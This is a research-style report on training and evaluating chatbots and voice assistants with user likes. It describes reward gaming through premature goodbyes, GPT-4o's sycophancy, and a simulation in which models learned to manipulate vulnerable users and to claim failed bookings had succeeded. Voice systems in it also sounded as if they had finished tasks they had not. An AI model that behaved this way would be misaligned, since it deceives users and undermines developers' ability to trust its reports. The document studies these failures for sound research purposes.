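The researchers trained a classifier on a million examples, each with up to ten earlier turns, to predict whether a reply would receive a heart, which users put on about 0.1% of messages. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the classifier's average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes in hearts. But it was poor at telling factual replies from non-factual ones, and the researchers expected it to improve only tone and style.

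Meta then trained three versions of a large Llama model. All three had the same weights on a helpfulness reward (0.7) and a safety reward (0.3), and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. It assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million messages.

| Version | Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
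|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are so rare, the estimates of these gains are imprecise even with a million messages per version. The 95% interval runs from about 1% to 19% for the moderate version and from 19% to 37% for the aggressive one. In absolute terms, the aggressive version received about 280 more hearts per million messages.

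The helpfulness scores come from a reward model trained on annotators' choices, not from people who judged the new replies. If the scores are on that model's original scale, a gap of 0.25 means annotators would prefer the baseline's reply about 56% of the time. The loss in helpfulness was probably modest, but it grew as the weight on hearts increased.

Most visibly, replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their average length changed by no more than 2%. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship.

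### Why the chatbot learned to say goodbye

Because users often give a heart as they leave, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message in the training data to receive one, and the classifier learned this association. A pleasant conversation tends to end with both a friendly goodbye and a heart, so users were probably rewarding the conversation rather than the goodbye. A model that says goodbye early cuts that conversation short.

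In one example, the chatbot answered a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting with them. In another, a user typed gibberish several times and got a new farewell each time. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. When a user said their day was going badly, the baseline ended its reply by asking what was on their mind. A reply that scored higher for hearts left out the question and offered a list of support resources.

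Han and colleagues noticed repetitive goodbyes only in the aggressive version, although replies containing "bye" had nearly tripled in the moderate one too. These replies can't explain much of the 28% increase in hearts. If they earned hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share of messages from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total. Most of the increase must have come from something else, presumably the warmer tone.

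The training set-up may have made the problem worse. Each reward model had its own set of requests, so the helpfulness model apparently didn't score the replies that the chatbot wrote to earn hearts. The researchers suggest rewarding predicted hearts only when a reply also scores well for helpfulness. A goodbye could then earn a reward when the user was leaving, but not when they had just said hello.

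A premature goodbye might be more annoying from a spoken assistant than from a text-based one. Someone typing can ignore it and continue, but a voice product might stop listening after saying goodbye.

### Whether hearts predict that people return

The team chose hearts over likes partly because of retention, which they defined as whether new users were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. They adjusted for several measures of first-day use, such as the number of messages sent. A first-day heart rate ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The same difference in the like rate was associated with 5% higher odds, and in the dislike rate with 7% lower odds.

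These correlations don't show that earning more hearts makes people stay. Someone who likes the chatbot on the first day is more likely both to give hearts and to come back. Ten percentage points is also a very large difference when only 0.1% of messages get a heart. If the heart rate is the share of messages with a heart, the aggressive version raised it by 0.028 percentage points. Even if the whole correlation were causal, that would increase the odds of staying by only about 0.02%.

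Han and colleagues don't report whether users of the versions trained on hearts returned more often. They suspect that the goodbyes may please people in the short term but reduce long-term use.

### Biases in predicted likes

A second team at Meta, which builds chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, ran into related problems. The team's paper, *CharacterFlywheel*, concludes that models trained to predict users' reactions are unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, and lists four biases.

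Users tend to give a thumbs-up to a chatbot's concrete answer rather than to the clarifying question that came before it. A model trained to predict likes therefore learns to favour wordy answers over questions, even when the question made the answer possible. This could be a particular problem in speech, where an assistant should ask if it can't tell whether the user said "Leeds" or "Leith".

Likes also cluster at the end of conversations, where thanks and good wishes are common. The developers connect this bias to the sycophancy in ChatGPT described below.

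The ratio of likes to dislikes varies with what people are doing, for example between romantic role-play and generating images. A model trained to predict likes and dislikes can therefore score well by recognising the activity without assessing the reply. This wouldn't help it choose between two replies on the same subject, but using its predictions as a reward could teach a chatbot to steer people towards subjects that attract likes.

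Finally, earlier turns carry over. If the user already seems happy, the predictor expects a like almost regardless of what the chatbot says next.

The developers also learned from a failed release, their twelfth version. Before launching it, they used two reward models to compare it with its predecessor. The new version won 70.7% of comparisons according to the reward model trained on conversations with the public, but only 43.7% according to the one trained on internal conversations. In the live test, use per active user fell by 2.9%. The chatbot had learned to give replies that one of the reward models overrated. Both models were trained on comparisons between replies, so the failure wasn't specific to likes. The developers now treat a win rate above 65% as a warning.

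*CharacterFlywheel* still uses predicted likes, but only as an extra score when ranking candidate replies for the chatbot to imitate. This limits how far a single round of training can go, because the models must already be able to write the replies they learn from. But it doesn't remove the danger. Han and colleagues also trained their chatbot by picking the best of four candidates, and after thousands of steps it was still saying goodbye too often. It probably matters more that the *CharacterFlywheel* team gives likes a smaller role and stops sooner.

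Some habits that spread during training have little to do with the reward. The developers removed all emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so emojis could no longer affect the score. The average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. The developers attribute this to the chatbot copying the style of earlier turns.

### Rewarding attention instead

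If likes are easily gamed, a developer might instead reward a chatbot for keeping people talking. Pang, Roller and colleagues tested several such signals in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023), using 3.1 million messages from Meta's BlenderBot. For each signal, they trained a classifier to predict how the user would respond, generated 20 candidate replies and chose the highest-scoring one. Annotators compared the chosen replies with the original chatbot's, and the researchers used a language model to check for bad behaviour.

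| What the classifier predicted | Lead over original replies | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original chatbot) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| The user replies | −1.0 points | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user writes at least 20 words | +12.0 points | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user replies with joy, in at least five words | +9.5 points | 8.5% | 6.0% |

In this test, approval was a better signal than attention. Choosing replies that people would answer made the chatbot more provocative. When replies were chosen to please people instead, the share of controversial ones halved, and annotators still preferred the chosen replies to the original.

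But a chatbot that never says anything controversial may also never disagree with users. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that it might avoid serious subjects such as social injustice. They measured friendliness but not whether the chatbot agreed with false claims, so their results can't rule out sycophancy.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

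The update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI says this signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But it adds that ratings can favour agreeable replies, and that this bias "likely" amplified the shift.

OpenAI doesn't present the ratings as the only cause. The update also changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and added more recent training data, among other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so generally. Outsiders can't calculate how much the ratings contributed, because OpenAI doesn't give the weights for its reward signals or results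 for a version trained without the ratings.

OpenAI released the update because its automatic tests looked good and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, even though some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. None of the automatic tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The expert testers' instructions didn't mention it either, and some testers were more concerned about the model's tone and style. The user trial measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, so it relied partly on the same signal that had shaped the model.

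OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let behaviour problems block a launch even when user trials looked good. It would also give more weight to hands-on testing, consider an opt-in trial phase before some releases, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction, but it didn't explain how it would measure that.

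### Where sycophancy comes from

*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) tracked sycophancy through every saved stage of training in fully open models and found that it arose mainly before preference training. The main sources were pre-training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text, and supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates example replies. This finding challenges the view that users make models sycophantic by rewarding flattery. The paper adds that blaming users' preferences draws attention away from developers, who choose the training data and benefit when flattery keeps people using the product.

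Preference training could still strengthen an existing tendency. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this happens when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the original model's highest-scoring replies. Suppose a model writes 100 replies to a request and 20 are sycophantic. The reward model ranks six of those 20 in its top ten and the other 14 at the very bottom. The sycophantic replies' average score may well be low, but they make up 60% of the top ten, so training that strongly favours the top replies will make sycophancy more common.

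The two results are compatible, because earlier training can teach a model to flatter users and training on likes can then reinforce the flattery. Removing likes from training may therefore not remove sycophancy. The results from the open models also can't establish what happened at OpenAI, which added its signal to a different model with different data.

### Likes for potentially harmful conversations

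*Who's in Charge?*, a 2026 study of conversations with Claude, examined whether users like replies that could harm them. The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could leave someone with false beliefs, lead them to adopt value judgments that aren't their own, or push them towards actions that don't fit their values. For example, Claude might agree that a user's partner is manipulative after hearing only one side of the story, or write a break-up message that the user sends unchanged.

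Severe cases were rare in the study's sample of about 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. According to Anthropic's summary, about one in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for false beliefs, one in 2,100 for distorted value judgments and one in 6,000 for distorted actions. Mild cases were much more common, at between one in 50 and one in 70 conversations for each kind.

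To study approval, the researchers used a separate set of 563,612 interactions that users had rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Overall, 79.8% of the ratings were likes. The share of likes was higher in conversations that an AI classifier had flagged for moderate or severe disempowerment potential, and this held for all three kinds of disempowerment potential.

The result doesn't establish that the potentially harmful replies caused the extra likes, because nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more balanced answer. People who ask for reassurance might be generous raters who would have liked that answer too. Each rating also covers the whole conversation, so the user may have liked a different part of it. The same pattern appeared across all subject areas, which makes it less likely that the subject alone explains it. But users chose whether to rate, and satisfied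 users may be especially willing to do so after a personal conversation.

Conversations received a smaller share of likes than the baseline when they contained signs that the user had acted on distorted value judgments or on Claude's directions. This is partly by definition, because the signs often included regret, such as a user saying "it wasn't me" about a message they had sent. Users who appeared to have adopted false beliefs still gave more likes than average. They presumably didn't know the beliefs were false, so they couldn't have used a dislike to warn the developer.

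Replacing likes with a more carefully trained reward might not be enough to prevent disempowering replies. The researchers had Claude write 3,600 test conversations, such as ones where a user asked what to do or wanted a claim confirmed. They kept the 360 most likely to draw disempowering replies, generated 32 new replies to each, and selected among these using a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. This did not reduce the share of disempowering replies, or increase it much. In one conversation, an exhausted user who hadn't eaten asked the assistant to "just decide for me". A reply that issued orders scored 0.838, while one that gave similar advice but left the choice to the user scored −0.139.

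Many people would agree with the reward model in that case. The user was tired, asked for a decision and got sensible instructions to eat something. The researchers accept that the ratings might reflect a lasting human desire to defer, and not just a weakness of short-term feedback. A like for such a reply isn't necessarily a mistake, so it's hard for developers to decide which likes to ignore.

### Learning whom to manipulate

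*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulated what would happen if a developer trained on user ratings without restraint, which real ratings can't show. It used KTO, the method that trains directly on single likes and dislikes. In each round, a small Llama model talked to simulated users, another language model decided whether they would like or dislike the replies, and KTO trained the Llama model on those decisions.

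Some simulated users liked responses that encouraged them to take drugs or steal, and within a few rounds of training the model was encouraging them. Others wanted to book a flight and were annoyed to hear that the booking had failed. The model sometimes told these users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip.

In a second experiment, only some of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. Background notes described these vulnerable users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the rest as independent. Even when 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice. An average like rate would hide this, and a random check of a few dozen conversations might miss it.

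The remedies worked only partly. Adding safety examples to the training data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour but improved the model's results on safety tests. Using an AI judge to remove bad conversations before training worked better but sometimes led the model to manipulate users in subtler ways. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

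The experiment shows that a small group of users who reward harm could be enough to teach a model harmful behaviour, if the model can recognise them. It doesn't show how often real users would reward harm, because the researchers designed these users to do so. The notes also made them easy to recognise, whereas in a real text chat the model would have to rely on what people write. A speech-to-speech model might also detect that someone sounds elderly, drunk or close to tears. No study has tested whether a model would learn to exploit such cues, but a developer who trains on likes from voice conversations should check for it.

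The false bookings are more directly relevant to spoken assistants. Users gave them likes because they couldn't see that the booking system had returned an error, and someone using a smart speaker without a screen sees even less.

### Would a warm voice make it worse?

A search of recent research found no experiment that varied the warmth of an assistant's voice and measured whether users gave more likes to sycophantic replies. Several studies cover parts of the question.

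Users appear to respond well to sycophancy in speech. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), people had spoken conversations with an AI that either took a side on an issue or stayed neutral. They felt more aligned with the AI when it was sycophantic, and the effect was about four points larger when it took a side. The paper suggests that the sycophancy made up for the disagreement. The study didn't compare different voices, or speech with text, so it can't show that the voice itself added anything.

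*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) reports that text models trained to sound warmer gave more wrong answers. The increase was about 3.4 percentage points larger when users stated their own beliefs in the question. A synthesiser that reads the same text in a gentler voice can't make the text less accurate, but a speech-to-speech model produces words and voice together. Training it to sound warm could therefore affect both, though this is an extrapolation from text.

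*Position* (2026), which argues that developers should optimise models for users' well-being, suggests that a model can confuse emotional support with agreement when ratings reward affirmation. A user who is frightened by something they believe may need comfort without being told that the belief is true.

A voice can also change how people judge the same words. Cohn and colleagues found that adding a synthetic voice made answers seem more accurate, and Broukhim and colleagues found that listeners who rated a reply's sound higher also rated its content higher. If users give likes to pleasant-sounding replies regardless of content, a speech-to-speech model trained on those likes could learn to sound pleasant instead of becoming more useful. Similarly, Meta's text chatbot trained on heart reactions mostly learned tone.

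How the user speaks has mattered less in tests so far. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026) measured sycophancy in models that take audio as input. Background noise from a café or forest had no consistent effect. The models tended to agree slightly too readily when the users' synthetic speech was faster, and accepted corrections a little more often when it was slower. There were many exceptions, and the study didn't examine the assistant's own voice.

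To test how a warm voice affects likes, researchers could write an accurate reply and a flattering but wrong one to each of several hundred questions, then record both in a warm voice and a neutral one. Each listener would hear one recording and could like it, dislike it or do nothing. If warmth raised the share of likes for the wrong replies more than for the accurate ones, training on likes for a warm-voiced assistant would carry a greater risk of sycophancy than training on likes for text replies.

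## Using likes and dislikes to evaluate spoken assistants

Developers can use likes and dislikes to test an assistant as well as to train it. They can give two versions to different groups of users and compare how often each gets a like, though this takes a huge number of replies. They can also turn rated conversations into a fixed test for later versions, but they then need a new judge because the original users aren't there to hear the new replies.

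### Comparing versions on live users

In a live comparison, the developer assigns users to versions at random. The number of replies each version has to give is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two like rates. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equal, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance, or power, of detecting a real difference. If the old version's like rate is 0.1%, a 10% relative rise takes it to 0.11%:

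n = 7.85 × (0.000999 + 0.001099) / 0.0001² ≈ 1.6 million

With that many replies each, the old version would get about 1,650 likes and the new one about 1,810. Meta's tests of its chatbot had at least a million messages per version, and a million would give only a 59% chance of detecting a 10% rise. The requirement depends heavily on the like rate and the size of the change:

| Old like rate | Relative rise | Replies per version |
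|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 6.4 million |
| 0.1% | 10% | 1.6 million |
| 0.1% | 28% | 230,000 |
| 5% | 10% | 31,000 |

These figures assume that every reply is independent, but some people like far more replies than others. If each user hears 20 replies and likes from the same user have a correlation of 0.05, the developer needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many replies.

Even in a large sample, the like rate can change because of a change in who gives ratings. Suppose users can press like only while looking at a screen. A quarter of replies reach someone who is looking, and 0.4% of those get a like, so the overall rate is 0.1%. A new version answers equally well but displays pictures with some replies, which raises the share of replies that reach someone looking to 27.5%. The like rate rises to 0.11%, the same change the developer hoped to detect. Random assignment doesn't prevent this,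 because the new version changed who could rate.

If likes rise by 10% only because users give more feedback overall, dislikes should rise by 10% too, so counting both would help reveal the cause. Counting dislikes wouldn't help if the new version ended with a friendly goodbye that prompted only satisfied users to press the button. A classifier can sometimes predict the result of a live test, as Meta's did with a correlation of 0.95, but it predicts likes rather than quality. Even a genuine rise in approval can mislead, as when OpenAI's trial users seemed to like the sycophantic GPT-4o update.

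### A test built from rated conversations

Hong and colleagues built UXBench from more than 70,000 logged interactions with a Chinese text assistant, whose users had agreed to share them. Its 7,400 cases cover 83 subject areas and average about five turns.

Dislikes alone would have produced few cases, so the researchers also looked for signs of displeasure in users' behaviour. In 40,000 sessions they counted:

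| Sign of displeasure | Number |
|---|---|
| Repeated the request | 10,337 |
| Rephrased the request | 4,773 |
| Moved on too quickly to have read the reply properly | 756 |
| Complained | 199 |
| Dismissed the reply | 187 |
| Pressed dislike | 65 |

Users repeated a request about 159 times as often as they pressed dislike. Some of those repeats were probably harmless, like many of those in the Japanese voice logs described earlier. A spoken assistant would need a different sign in place of the one based on reading speed, perhaps barge-in (the user talking over the assistant).

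The benchmark sets three tasks, which the researchers gave to 26 language models:

| Task | Cases | What the model does | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 2,000 | Predicts whether a user's feedback was positive or negative | 75.3% correct |
| Reply | 4,900 | Answers a request whose original answer drew negative feedback | 57.1% rated good |
| Recover | 500 | Responds to a user's complaint | 12.8% rated good |

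Half of the judging cases had positive feedback, so guessing would score 50%. The most accurate model, Claude Opus 4.7, recognised 89.1% of the replies that had pleased users but only 61.5% of those that hadn't. All 26 models were too generous, especially DeepSeek V3, which recognised 99.7% of the good replies and 11.6% of the bad ones. Hong and colleagues suspect that models tend to check for factual errors, whereas these users mostly objected to things like wordiness and emotional insensitivity.

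Three strong models were worse at catching bad replies when they used rating scales instead of a yes-or-no verdict; with the scales, they caught 43% to 59% of them. Having a model first infer what kind of person the user was raised accuracy by an average of 4.5 points across five models.

The researchers also trained their own judge on about 17,000 more recent replies with explicit user feedback. It reached 77.2% accuracy and identified 72.4% of the bad replies, but it also labeled 17.9% of the good ones as bad, compared with 10.9% for Claude Opus 4.7.

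Those false alarms would matter a great deal in ordinary use, where good replies are much more common than in the test. Suppose 90 of every 100 replies please users. The trained judge would correctly flag about seven bad replies and wrongly flag 16 good ones, for an apparent satisfaction rate of 77%. A developer who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

true share of good replies = (share judged good − 0.276) / (0.821 − 0.276)

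Here 0.821 is the share of good replies that the judge accepts, and 0.276 is the share of bad replies it accepts. With the unrounded share of 76.65%, the formula gives 90%. The formula works only if the judge makes mistakes at the same rates on ordinary replies as on the test.

The trained judge also scored the other two tasks. The researchers had reason not to use a general model, because some favoured replies from their own model families. In paired comparisons, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave those replies 75% to 84% of the wins. When five human experts compared replies that the trained judge had labelled good and bad, they preferred the good one 83.3% of the time. That check used only 30 pairs, and it is weak evidence of the judge's accuracy on replies that were hard for it to separate.

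### What past failures say about ordinary use

A test built from disliked replies concentrates on requests that an assistant has already handled badly. With the same judge, models averaged 69% to 84% on three standard English test sets but 46% on the UXBench requests. The difference in language may explain part of the gap, since the judge was trained on Chinese conversations.

A score on such a test can't show whether a new version is better overall. Suppose the old version satisfied users on 90% of requests, and the new one succeeds on 57% of the rest, which adds 5.7 percentage points. If the new version fails on 3% of the requests that the old one handled well, it loses 2.7 points and is still better overall. If it fails on 10% of them, it loses 9 points and is worse overall. The test score is 57% in both cases, because the test leaves out the requests that the old version handled well.

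The developer should also have the old version answer the disliked requests again. Its replies vary between attempts, and some dislikes had little to do with the reply, so even an unchanged assistant would appear to fix some of its failures. The new version's results are evidence of progress only if they are better than those from the old version's second attempt.

The test misses errors that users didn't notice. It also misses hearing and timing faults if the developer stored only transcripts. Audio with timestamps would preserve these faults, but it can only be used to test a new version up to the point where that version behaves differently. In the Leeds example, if the new version had waited for the woman to finish, the conversation would have been different from then on.

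### Whether AI judges can replace listeners

Having people listen to the new replies is slow and expensive, so developers use audio language models as judges. These models take in recordings and return a score or a preference. Several audits in 2026 tested them by changing one thing at a time and checking whether the output changed when it should.

Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, tested six judges of speech quality, five of which could compare two recordings. Fifteen people judged some of the same pairs. The figures show how often each group preferred the altered recording, with a tie counting as half:

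| Altered recording | Compared with | AI judges | Listeners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six decibels louder | The same recording | 57.8% | 61.2% |
| Richer wording | Plainer wording with the same meaning | 70.7% | 54.7% |
| Happy delivery | Neutral delivery | 53.1% | 40.7% |
| Sad delivery | Neutral delivery | 40.3% | 21.7% |

The judges and the listeners both preferred the louder of two otherwise identical recordings, so a developer should equalise the volume whoever is judging. The judges' preference for richer wording is more of a concern because listeners barely shared it. Length alone doesn't explain that preference, since the judges liked the plainer recording less when it was lengthened with silence or repeated words. The judges also leaned towards happy speech while listeners leaned away from it, so a developer who followed the judges could make an assistant more cheerful than people want.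 The listeners' figures are rough, however, because they come from only 60 pairs in total.

The judges' explanations didn't reveal what had influenced their choices, because they used general terms such as "naturalness" and "prosody" whatever had changed. One judge preferred louder recordings, but its explanations never used a word such as "loud" or "quiet". Huo and colleagues recommend equalising volume, trimming silence at the start and end, and presenting every pair in both orders.

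These tests concerned the quality of a recording, but judging an assistant also requires deciding whether its reply suits the user's tone. Miller, Chandra and Saligrama (2026) tested this in *Do Audio Language Models Use Paralinguistic Evidence?* They synthesised the same sentence in two tones, such as angry and sad, and wrote a suitable reply to each. A judge heard one version and chose between the replies, so a judge that ignored the tone would score about 50%.

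The best judge, Gemini-3-Pro, scored 55.2%, or 65.3% when instructed to consider emotion. The task was hard for people too, with seven students scoring between 54% and 72%. But when Gemini-3-Pro had to match both versions of the sentence to the replies, it scored 91.0%. It could evidently detect the difference, but often failed to use it when given only one version, which is all a judge of real conversations would have.

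Human judges did much better than AI judges on longer conversations. In these, the user became frustrated at one of two points, and the right reply addressed what had gone wrong there. Human judges had a median score of 90%, while no AI judge scored above 54.5%. The Leeds example poses a similar problem. If the woman's voice was strained from the start, she was probably worried about her sister, but if it hardened only after the assistant cut in, she was annoyed by the interruption.

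Developers sometimes give a judge extra information, such as an emotion label from separate software. Park, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Protocol-Level Shortcuts in Large Audio Language Model Judges for Speech Evaluation*, found that this can make the judge less accurate. When given a deliberately wrong label along with the audio, five of six judges identified the emotion correctly in at most 10% of recordings. Without the label, Gemini-3-Flash was correct in 47%. When asked which language someone was speaking, the four judges that could reliably tell from the audio ignored wrong labels. Extra information is therefore riskiest on questions that judges can't reliably answer from the audio, which are also the ones where they most need help.

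The same audit found that some judges chose by position. When the researchers joined two recordings into one file, Qwen3-Omni-Thinking always picked the recording in the same position. Gemini-3-Flash did this for only 5% of pairs that contrasted clean and noisy speech, but for 42% of pairs that differed in naturalness. Presenting each pair in both orders stops such a judge from favouring one assistant, but when its two verdicts cancel out, the developer learns nothing from that pair.

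A judge could therefore be useful for finding background noise but useless for deciding whether a reply was kind enough. A developer would have to compare its answers with those of human listeners on each kind of question before relying on it.

### Public voice arenas

In a voice arena, people speak to two anonymous systems and vote for the one they prefer. An early example, *Talk Arena* (2024), used live conversations to compare five audio models and checked the results against 18 conventional tests. Newer arenas differ in whether people ask their own questions and whether they hold a full conversation with both systems.

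*Voice Showdown* (Gosai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes an arena inside a chat app run by the company Scale. For fewer than 5% of spoken requests, the app offers two replies, one from the model the user was already talking to and one from a rival. It gives the current model a new voice so that the user can't recognise it, and matches the two voices by gender. It also holds back the faster reply until both are ready. This isolates the quality of the replies, but removes a difference in speed that users would normally notice.

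After voting on spoken replies, people can say whether the losing model misheard them, gave an insufficient answer or sounded worse. For requests under ten seconds, mishearing was the most common complaint, at 38%. Poor content accounted for 23% of failures on the first turn and 43% from the eleventh turn onwards. Mishearing caused 51% of GPT Realtime 1.5's failures. A user who mentioned an interview with "Quest Management" got information about risk management. A like rate would have shown that the model was unpopular, but not that mishearing was its main problem.

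The votes also reflect things other than sound. Users preferred longer replies, and formatting had a small effect because the app displays a transcript. After the researchers adjusted for both, GPT-4o Audio moved from level with Gemini 2.5 Flash Audio to 27 points ahead. The arena doesn't yet cover full-duplex conversation. Gosai and colleagues say that interruptions and overlapping speech can't be reduced to a choice between two replies.

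In August 2026, the company Artificial Analysis launched an arena based on whole conversations. According to its *Speech Agent Arena Overview*, a paid participant receives a task, such as booking a dental check-up for Tuesday at 9:30, and calls two hidden systems in turn. The participant must then choose one and cannot declare a tie. In 15 of the 35 scenarios, the system must also take an action, such as making the booking. Language models then check the records to see whether the system did so correctly, according to the company's *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*.

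In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard* listed 21 systems, including these:

| System | Preference score | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (minimal) | 1,046 | 74.6% |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 1,000 | 85.1% |
| ElevenLabs Agents (a cascaded system) | 937 | 90.5% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 (high) | 908 | 94.7% |
| Qwen Audio 3.0 Realtime Plus | 699 | 77.8% |

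The preference scores are Elo ratings. On the usual Elo scale, the Gemini model's 138-point lead means that people would choose it over the Grok model about 69% of the time. Yet the Gemini model failed 25% of its tasks, and the Grok model failed about 5%. Across all 21 systems, the rank correlation between preference and task completion is only about 0.29.

Artificial Analysis' *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (2026) offers a partial explanation. In some conversations, the system sounded as though it had completed the task when it hadn't. This is direct evidence from speech that users can miss a serious failure. Preferred systems also tended to answer faster. The Gemini model took 0.96 seconds to start speaking and the Qwen model took 1.54, though the two differ in many other ways.

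The participants had no stake in the result. A real user who arrived at the dentist and found no appointment would probably change their vote. The preference scores include the 20 scenarios that required no action, so the two columns don't cover exactly the same calls.

Artificial Analysis combines both measures in an index that gives equal weight to preference, task completion, spoken reasoning and simulated customer-service calls. Riley (2026) reported in the technology news outlet SiliconANGLE that Grok Voice 3.0 led the index in October with 86.9, ahead of GPT-Live-1 on 83.2 and Gemini 3.8 Live on 82.6. A system could become more pleasant but less dependable and keep the same rank on such an index, so a developer choosing between systems should look at the separate scores.

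### Combining ratings, listening tests and error checks

Before releasing a new version, a developer could run a listening test on requests drawn at random from all conversations, including those where the user hung up. Detecting that listeners prefer the new version 55% of the time, with 80% power, takes about 780 choices, compared with 1.6 million replies per version in the live test. Those choices would cost about $350 at the pay and listening times in Broukhim and colleagues' study. One listener's choice is unreliable, but having 780 people each judge a different pair would give the developer more information about the versions than having nine people judge each of 87 pairs. The sample can include only users who share their recordings, so the developer should check that they resemble other users.

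Listeners won't catch most false statements, so the developer also needs fact-checkers. If 8% of the old version's replies contain an unnoticed error, checking about 550 random replies from each version would probably reveal whether the new version had halved that rate. Detecting a rise from 8% to 10% would take about 3,200 replies from each. Extra checks could target replies that contain times, prices or medical advice, where errors do the most harm. For bookings and other actions, software can compare what the assistant told the user with what the system recorded. These targeted checks can't replace the random sample, because their error rates don't apply to replies in general.

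An AI judge could reduce the work by picking out recordings with noise or long silences for people to hear. People should also check some of the recordings it passes, or the developer won't know what it misses.

The new version could then go to a small share of users. Their likes and dislikes can expose problems that no listening test includes, such as road noise, a weak connection or an accent that the recogniser handles badly. The developer should record which device each user used and count dislikes and interruptions as well as likes. Disliked conversations and a random sample of ordinary ones can become test cases for the next version.

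These measures will sometimes conflict. If likes rise while more bookings fail, the developer should hold the release, because many users who press like don't yet know that their booking failed.
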